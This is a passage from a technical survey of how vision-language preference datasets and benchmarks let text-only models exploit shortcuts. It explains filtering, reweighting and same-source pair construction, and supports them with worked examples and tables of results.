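There is a deeper problem with this kind of negative. As with SugarCrepe's added objects, a trained probe can reverse its rule and reject the more expected text. If the rejected response is the more expected one in a share $e$ of the pairs, the probe can reach an accuracy of

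$$\max(e,\,1-e).$$

The value of $e$ is near 0 when the negatives are implausible and near 1 when the language prior favours them. The two extremes are equally bad, because this kind of text cue disappears only when $e$ is about one half.

A model that learns to reject the expected answer will also make new mistakes, since expected answers are usually true. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this. It studies questions that take an object for granted, such as "What is the color of the chair?" for a picture without a chair. Its method, HalluVL-DPO, gives the model being trained a correct hint about which objects are present to get a good response, and a false hint to get a bad one. It removes the hints before training.

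Giving a hint to only one response in a pair tended to make descriptions noticeably shorter or longer, so training could reward length. Khayatan and colleagues therefore gave hints to both responses in some pairs. In others, they took a finished description, replaced one sentence with the start of a false statement about an absent object, and let the model continue. A separate language model wrote another group of rejected responses, which keep the object but give it a wrong attribute.

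CP-Bench tests models separately on questions with true and false assumptions. Each row below gives the share of questions for which a model correctly treated the object as present or absent. The weighted version counts pairs more when their responses differ more in meaning.

| Model | Object absent (%) | Object present (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.5 | 100.0 | 50.3 |
| after HalluVL-DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | 73.4 |
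| after weighted HalluVL-DPO | 73.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2 | 88.0 | 53.6 |
| after HalluVL-DPO | 63.4 | 75.3 | 69.3 |
| after weighted HalluVL-DPO | 75.0 | 69.6 | 72.3 |

LLaVA's perfect score on present objects was weak evidence that it recognized them, because the model accepted almost every assumption. The average across present and absent objects is a fairer measure, since a model that always accepts or always objects gets 50%. The rise to about 70% is therefore a real improvement in telling present objects from absent ones. But the trained models deny or decline to confirm about a quarter to a third of the objects that are there. On Khayatan and colleagues' own test, LLaVA's recognition of present objects also fell, from 94.9% to 87.4%, while its recognition that a typical object was missing rose from 58.5% to 76.5%.

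This happened even though the training data contained twice as many presupposition questions about present objects as about absent ones. Balancing the totals is not enough, as Goyal and colleagues argued for VQA v2. A dataset with an image of a polar bear should also contain an image of a brown bear, with the same question and the same two answers.

### Pairs from the model's own responses

When GPT-4V makes a negative example by corrupting a response that another model or a person wrote, the difference in authorship can reveal which response is the negative. Sampling both responses from one model under the same prompt removes this difference, so style can predict the label only where it is correlated with accuracy.

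*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) uses this approach in a method called ViPSy. The model to be trained describes a photograph several times, and an image generator draws a picture from each description. A larger vision-language model, the judge, compares each drawing with the photograph and notes which objects appear in both. Objects that recur across the comparisons go into a list. Guided by this list, the model writes eight new descriptions of the photograph, and the judge selects the best-grounded and the worst-grounded. DPO uses only the photograph, the original prompt and these two descriptions, so the training data contains no generated images or their artifacts.

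For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of hallucinating responses on Object HalBench dropped from 51.3% to 4.0%. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 5.3%. Accuracy on MMVP rose from 23.3% to 30.6%. Sampling and judging accounted for most of the improvement. Without the list of objects, they cut the average of five hallucination measures from 25.24 to 7.14, and adding the list lowered it to 3.72.

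In another experiment, Nam and Jeong had other models write the eight descriptions, and the hallucination average came out between 11.22 and 16.00. Both descriptions in a pair still came from the same model, so the result doesn't prove that matched authorship removes a style shortcut. The experiment instead changed how closely the descriptions matched LLaVA's own way of writing. DPO can only lower the probability of mistakes that appear in the data, and another model's mistakes may be ones that LLaVA would rarely make. The result therefore supports training on a model's own responses, but for a reason separate from shortcuts.

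Two descriptions by the same author can still differ in length. Suppose each statement has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. A description with 10 statements then has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 20 has a 64% chance. A judge who looks for errors will therefore tend to reject the longer description, and a model trained on those judgments can learn to say less, which improves its score on measures like CHAIR. ViPSy's gain on MMVP is reassuring because a model can't answer those questions better by being brief. A developer could remove the length cue by picking the best and worst descriptions from among those of similar length.

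Two other judges agreed with the original choice in 98.4% and 95.8% of cases. The choice is therefore stable across judges, but they may all prefer certain wording. Giving one judge the descriptions without the photograph would show how much of the agreement depends on the image.

A model's own responses can also be too similar to each other. Wadhawan and colleagues found that 20% of the pairs were duplicates in SIMA, a dataset in which the model both writes and judges the responses. The model's accuracy on SIMA's training pairs stayed around 50%. Such pairs contain almost no signal, so the model can't learn a shortcut from them.

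### A pair designed from start to finish

These methods can be combined. Suppose a developer has a photograph of a man at a bus stop with a yellow umbrella, and wants a pair that teaches a model to check an object's colour.

1. *Choose the fact.* The umbrella is large enough to remain visible after the encoder shrinks the picture, and only one is in view. The developer picks two colours that it does not have, blue and red. Both are ordinary for umbrellas.
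2. *Edit the photograph twice.* One instruction turns the yellow umbrella blue, the other turns it red, and the wording is otherwise identical. Both pictures have now been through the same editor once, with a change of the same size in the same place, so traces of editing should not separate them.
3. *Treat the files alike.* A program copies the original pixels back outside the umbrella, using one mask for both pictures, and saves them with the same dimensions, format and compression.
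4. *Get the wording from the model.* The model to be trained answers the question "What is the man holding?" for one of the two pictures, chosen at random. It might write "The man at the bus stop is holding a blue umbrella." The developer corrects the colour if necessary and makes the second response by changing "blue" to "red". The responses have the same author and, if each colour is a single token, the same length.
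5. *Check the result.* Reviewers see one picture at a time and name the colour without knowing the intended answer. They also look for other changes, such as a reflection in the wet pavement that is still yellow. If either picture fails, the developer discards both, because keeping one would leave a one-sided example.
6. *Use all four combinations.* Each response is right for one picture and wrong for the other, so a symmetric loss does not reward a general preference for red umbrellas.

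The random choice in step 4 prevents a subtler shortcut. If the original wording always came from the blue picture, a model could learn to match pictures edited to blue with unedited sentences. On a large dataset, the developer can test for this by training a probe to predict the matching picture, given only which instruction produced each picture and which response has the original wording. The probe should do no better than chance, provided the developer replaces the colour names in the instructions with randomly assigned neutral labels.

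Every picture in this design is edited, so the training mix also needs pairs of untouched photographs, both from the same collection. Otherwise the model will be trained to make the comparison only on edited images. The design also works better for colours than for most other facts. For a relation, the developer might start with a photograph of a cup in front of a laptop, then move the cup to the left in one edit and to the right in the other. The editor must then fill in what the cup had covered, and it will fail far more often than when it changes a colour.

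## Filtering and reweighting pairs that a blind model can solve

Developers can filter or reweight the pairs in an existing dataset. Filtering removes pairs until a blind model does no better than chance on the rest. Reweighting keeps every pair but gives less weight to those a blind model solves easily.

### Adversarial refinement in SugarCrepe

Hsieh and colleagues filtered SugarCrepe with a procedure they call adversarial refinement.

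1. They score both captions of each example with Vera, the plausibility model, and subtract the false caption's score from the true caption's. They do the same with the grammar model. Each difference, or score gap, lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the model prefers the true caption.
2. They place the examples on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with one axis for each gap.
3. They compare each cell with its opposite, the cell where both gaps have the reverse sign. They keep every example in the emptier of the two and draw the same number at random from the fuller one.

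Suppose there are 1,000 examples and only eight cells. The table gives the number in each cell before and after refinement.

| | Vera gap −1 to −0.5 | Vera gap −0.5 to 0 | Vera gap 0 to 0.5 | Vera gap 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar gap above 0 | 20 → 20 | 130 → 130 | 260 → 120 | 190 → 30 |
| Grammar gap below 0 | 30 → 30 | 120 → 120 | 170 → 130 | 80 → 20 |

The top right cell has 190 examples and the opposite cell, at the bottom left, has 30, so filtering keeps 30 in each. Before filtering, Vera scored the true caption higher in 700 of the 1,000 examples, and the grammar model did so in 600. After filtering, 600 examples remain, and each model scores the true caption higher in 300 of them.

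The grid brings each model's accuracy to 50% and also keeps a probe from using the size of the gap to identify the true caption. Suppose Vera's gap were 0.6 in the half of the examples where it scored the true caption higher and −0.1 in the half where it scored the false one higher. Its accuracy would be 50%, but a probe could always find the true caption by choosing the higher-scoring one when the gap was large and the lower-scoring one when it was small. Refinement prevents this because a large positive gap survives only if an equally large negative one balances it.

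### Models that did not serve as filters

The protection did not extend to the other text-only models that Udandarao and colleagues tried. Two of them belong to the same family as the grammar model but were fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases.

| Text-only model | Added object (%) | Replaced relation (%) | Average of seven subsets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar model used as a filter | 46.2 | 53.1 | 52.7 |
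| Same family, trained on MRPC | 88.5 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| Same family, trained on QQP | 96.6 | 63.1 | 68.5 |
| flan-t5-xl | 97.2 | 74.0 | 79.5 |

Refinement balances only two scores, so a model with different training can still respond to text features that those scores don't reflect.

Some cues are also beyond the reach of any filter. If a cue gives the right answer in a share $p$ of the pairs, where $p$ is at least one half, the largest subset in which it is no better than chance contains a share

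$$2(1-p)$$

of them: all the pairs where the cue fails and an equal number where it works. In the example above, Vera was right 70% of the time and 60% of the examples survived. But when ChatGPT adds an object to a caption, the false caption is almost always the longer one. With $p$ close to 1, hardly any pairs exist that could balance the cue, so a filter would have to discard nearly the whole subset.

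Stronger filters catch more cues but can remove more data. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered four language tests with AFLite, an algorithm that repeatedly drops the examples that simple classifiers predict most easily. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the examples. Stronger filter models left fewer examples on two of the tests, with no consistent pattern on the other two.

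*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes an arms race between filters and models. It reports that the best score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test built with adversarial filtering, rose from an initial 47% to 93%. Some of that rise must come from better language ability, so the scores don't show how many new cues the later models found.

### Balancing against three text-only models

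The benchmark in *Where Does Composition Break?*, from September 2026, uses more text-only models at more stages. Two language models first compare each negative caption with the true one. The negative passes if the average difference in log-likelihood is at most 5 for a replaced object or attribute and at most 8 for a replaced relation. Even the stricter limit allows one caption to be about 150 times as probable as the other.

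A program then balances the questions against the language model GPT-2 Large, Vera, and a grammar classifier. It removes about 1% of the questions at a time, starting with those that contribute most to the models' deviation from chance. The allowed deviation is two percentage points or two standard errors, whichever is larger, and the program keeps at least a quarter of the questions at each level of caption complexity.

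Before balancing, GPT-2 preferred the true caption in up to 75% of the pairs of full captions. After balancing, all three models preferred it in close to 50%. The program kept 45% of the questions about captions with objects and attributes, 31% for captions with objects and relations, and 27% for captions with objects, attributes and relations.

Each item in another part of the benchmark has one true caption and four false ones, so random guessing is correct 20% of the time. The table shows how often each text-only model ranked the true caption first, before and after balancing.

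| Caption contains | What the negatives replace | Questions kept (%) | Vera (%) | Grammar (%) | GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, attributes | object | 25 | 21 → 20 | 8 → 18 | 13 → 14 |
| Objects, attributes | attribute | 64 | 24 → 20 | 14 → 19 | 24 → 20 |
| Objects, relations | object | 43 | 29 → 19 | 12 → 18 | 14 → 18 |
| Objects, relations | relation | 55 | 36 → 20 | 17 → 20 | 28 → 20 |
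| All three | object | 53 | 31 → 20 | 13 → 19 | 15 → 19 |
| All three | attribute | 60 | 23 → 20 | 17 → 19 | 25 → 19 |
| All three | relation | 60 | 34 → 19 | 16 → 19 | 29 → 18 |

GPT-2's 14% in the top row is still clearly below chance. That set shrank to the permitted minimum of 25%, which probably stopped the program from going further. The remaining cue is weak if used simply, because avoiding GPT-2's top choice and guessing among the other four captions gives the right answer 21.5% of the time.

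All the text-only scores the paper reports after balancing come from the three models used for balancing, so they can't reveal the kind of failure found in SugarCrepe. There is reason to expect a better result than SugarCrepe's, because the negatives replace words instead of adding them and are about as long as the true captions. Balancing with the two language models also removed the largest differences in likelihood, the score that LLaMA exploited in SugarCrepe.

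However, the pairwise balancing counts only how often each model scores the true caption higher. It ignores the size of the gaps and how the models' choices combine. Suppose all three models score the true caption higher in a quarter of the pairs. In the other three quarters, exactly one model does, and each of the three is that model equally often. Every model is then right exactly half of the time, but the majority is wrong in three quarters of the pairs, so reversing the majority vote gives 75% accuracy. Choosing the caption that an odd number of models score higher gives 100%. This case is extreme, but a probe trained on all three scores would show whether any similar pattern remains. SugarCrepe's grid rules out such combinations for two models. With a third axis, the same grid would have a million cells, most of them empty.

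Brown and colleagues wrote a separate filter for each type of question in VSI-Bench, the test of spatial understanding from video. The filters use only statistics of the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, and they removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. They then tested LLaVA-Video-7B, which took no part in the filtering, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 separate questions made with the same templates. Its score without the video fell from 44.7 on the full benchmark to 32.0 on the filtered one, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7.

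Video added 16.7 points on the filtered questions, compared with 12.4 on the full set. Removing the same number of questions at random left the average gain at 12.4 points. An automated version, which removes the questions with the highest blind scores in batches and retrains the probe after each batch, produced gains of 14.1 to 14.7 points. Filtering can thus help even with a model that was not used for filtering.

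But much remained for a blind model to exploit, since fine-tuning still raised the model's blind score by 11.7 points on the filtered questions, compared with 18.8 on the full set. Filtering also changed what the benchmark measures, because it removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

### The Shortcut-Failure Coefficient

Li, Wen and colleagues keep all the pairs and change their weights during training. They train two reward models side by side from the same starting weights. The main model receives the image and the text-only model doesn't. For a given pair, let $\mathcal L$ be the main model's loss and $\mathcal L_t$ the text-only model's. The pair's weight is the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient,

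$$\text{SFC} = \frac{\mathcal L_t}{\mathcal L + \mathcal L_t},$$

and the main model minimises the average of $\text{SFC}\cdot\mathcal L$. The program treats the coefficient as a fixed number in each update, so the main model can't lower its loss by manipulating the weights. After training, the developer discards the text-only model, so using the reward model costs no more than before.

The idea comes from image classification. *Learning from Failure* (2020) trains a deliberately biased classifier alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that the biased one finds hard. The weight, as given in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022), is the same ratio of losses. Li, Wen and colleagues changed the source of the bias by giving their second model no image.

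If the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 on each of two pairs, its loss on each is $\mathcal L = -\ln 0.80 = 0.22$. On the easy pair, the text-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, so $\mathcal L_t = 0.05$ and the weight is $0.05/0.27 = 0.19$. On the hard pair, it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.20, so $\mathcal L_t = 1.61$ and the weight is $1.61/1.83 = 0.88$, which is 4.7 times the easy pair's weight.

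The coefficient compares two models and does not measure how easy a pair is. If both models give the correct label a probability of 0.95, the coefficient is 0.5, the same as when both are guessing. It drops below 0.5 only when the text-only model gives the correct label a higher probability than the main model does. That tends to happen on pairs with a text cue, because the text-only model trains on them at full weight and the main model at reduced weight.

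Reweighting also depends on the number of passes through the data. Li, Wen and colleagues trained for a single pass, so the text-only model scored each pair before training on it. Over many passes, the model could memorise pairs that contain no general cue, and reweighting would wrongly reduce their weight.

#### Transfer to other datasets

On the transfer tests used for the ordinary reward models, reweighting raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5%. Accuracy on the training dataset's own held-out pairs fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. In all six transfers, the main model's accuracy depended less on whether the text-only model was right. The gain in transfer was smaller for smaller models, at 6.8 points with 4 billion parameters and 6.4 with 2 billion, compared with 10.4 with 8 billion.

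The reward models also became better at picking the best of 64 answers. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with ordinary training to the result with reweighted training.

| Reward model trained on | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
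| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

All nine scores rose with reweighting. Some of the gains are too small to mean much individually, but three of the ordinary reward models' scores had been worse than with no selection, and all three rose above that level.

This is good evidence that reweighting produces a more useful reward model, but less direct evidence that the model uses the image more, because it could also transfer better by relying on text cues that hold across datasets. To check, a developer could train a third model on the same reweighted pairs without the images. If that model transferred just as well, the image would not explain the gain.

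### Lost pairs, wrong labels and true regularities

Filtering can remove most of the data in the preference datasets from the earlier tests. If $p$ is the text-only reward models' held-out accuracy, the $2(1-p)$ limit leaves about 29% of VLFeedback, 29% of RLHF-V and 1% of POVID, which is about 160 of POVID's roughly 16,300 training examples.

Reweighting wastes less data than filtering. Suppose 85% of the pairs have the weight of the easy pair above and 15% have that of the hard pair. The effective sample size, by a standard measure that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares, is 58% of the original number of pairs. A filter would leave 30%.

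Wrong labels are a problem for both filtering and reweighting, because the predictions of a blind model that has learned a sensible rule will not match them. A filter keeps every pair on which the blind model fails, including mislabelled ones, and discards many of the pairs on which it succeeds. Suppose 2% of a dataset's labels are wrong and the blind model fails on all of those pairs. If the filter keeps 30% of the data, the share of wrong labels rises to almost 7%.

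The effect of reweighting also depends on the main model, because a pair's influence on an update is its weight times $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability the main model gives the recorded label.

| Pair | Text-only model's probability for the label | Main model's probability for the label | SFC | Influence, ordinary training | Influence, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy from text | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
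| Hard from text | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Wrong label | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The mislabelled pair gets a smaller weight than the hard one because the main model, which has the image, also predicts a different label. This partly protects against amplifying label errors. Suppose 83% of a dataset's pairs are like the first row, 15% like the second and 2% like the third. Reweighting then raises the hard pairs' share of the total influence from 14% to 41%, a benefit much larger than the harm of raising the mislabelled pairs' share from 8% to 11%.

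Reweighting can fail when the cue is nearly perfect. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) tested several debiasing methods on pictures of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour and 1% of the labels were random. Training with *Learning from Failure* collapsed after a few iterations, while training with the other methods did not. Colour predicted every correct label, so the extra weight would have gone to the mislabelled examples. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* likewise found that two methods using the ratio of losses fell behind ordinary training as the share of wrong labels grew.

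POVID comes closest to that situation, since the text-only model is right on 99.5% of its pairs. If only 0.5% of the labels were wrong, they could account for all of the model's errors. Reweighting nevertheless improved the POVID reward model on all three tasks. The text-only model also trains with an ordinary loss, while *Learning from Failure* uses one that amplifies the bias. Still, a developer should read the pairs with the highest weights and correct any wrong labels before training.

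Filtering and reweighting also remove regularities that are true. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that too little balancing leaves cues in the data, while too much removes everything a model could learn. Their example is the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, but the two together determine it. If a developer also balanced the combinations of inputs, each combination would occur equally often with each output, leaving the model nothing to learn.

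With image-text data, a developer can balance the captions and the photographs separately, as in the sofa table, and stop there. This is a natural stopping point because it leaves the match between captions and photographs intact.

That answer doesn't cover Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection, that models need default assumptions when the context is incomplete. If a dark photograph of a kitchen doesn't show whether there is a sink, it is reasonable to assume that there probably is one. Reweighting makes a reward model less likely to learn such defaults from the preference data. It can also suppress legitimate text cues, such as an answer's failure to address the question. Suppose the text-only model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on such a pair and the main model gives it only 0.10. The weight is then 0.02, so the main model learns almost nothing from its mistake. Some of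 the 1.2-point drop on the original datasets may come from losing these defaults and cues, although a model that stops using artifacts should lose some accuracy there anyway.

### Change the weights or change the source

Li, Wen and colleagues chose reweighting because they doubt that anyone can remove every cue from a large dataset. Udandarao and colleagues similarly assume that some other model will always find a difference the filter missed, but they recommend taking the correct and incorrect items from the same source, either all real or all generated in the same way. They also recommend using several positives and negatives per image and requiring models to match several images and captions at once.

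Part of the disagreement comes from the purpose of the data. A benchmark will be used to test models that don't exist yet, so filtering it with today's models gives little assurance that later ones won't exploit it. Training data only has to suit the model being trained. The text-only model of Li, Wen and colleagues is well placed to find the cues that the main model could exploit, because it starts from the same weights and learns from the same pairs. Vera and the grammar model had no such connection to the models that later exploited SugarCrepe.

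Reweighting corrects only for the cues that the text-only model learns. It misses traces in rejected images, and Li, Wen and colleagues suggest using an image-only model for these instead. Neither kind of model can detect a cue that exists only in the combination of image and text. Drawing both examples in a pair from the same source can remove such a cue even if it goes undetected, though the examples may still differ in length or plausibility.

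The case for giving both responses a common source is stronger for new data, because reweighting can't supply pairs that the dataset lacks. Judging by a blind model's held-out accuracy, the text would mislead it on only about 80 of POVID's training examples. These cover few kinds of error, and giving them more weight doesn't change that. A developer could instead make new pairs with a placebo edit in the chosen response, then reweight them to counter the cues that remain.
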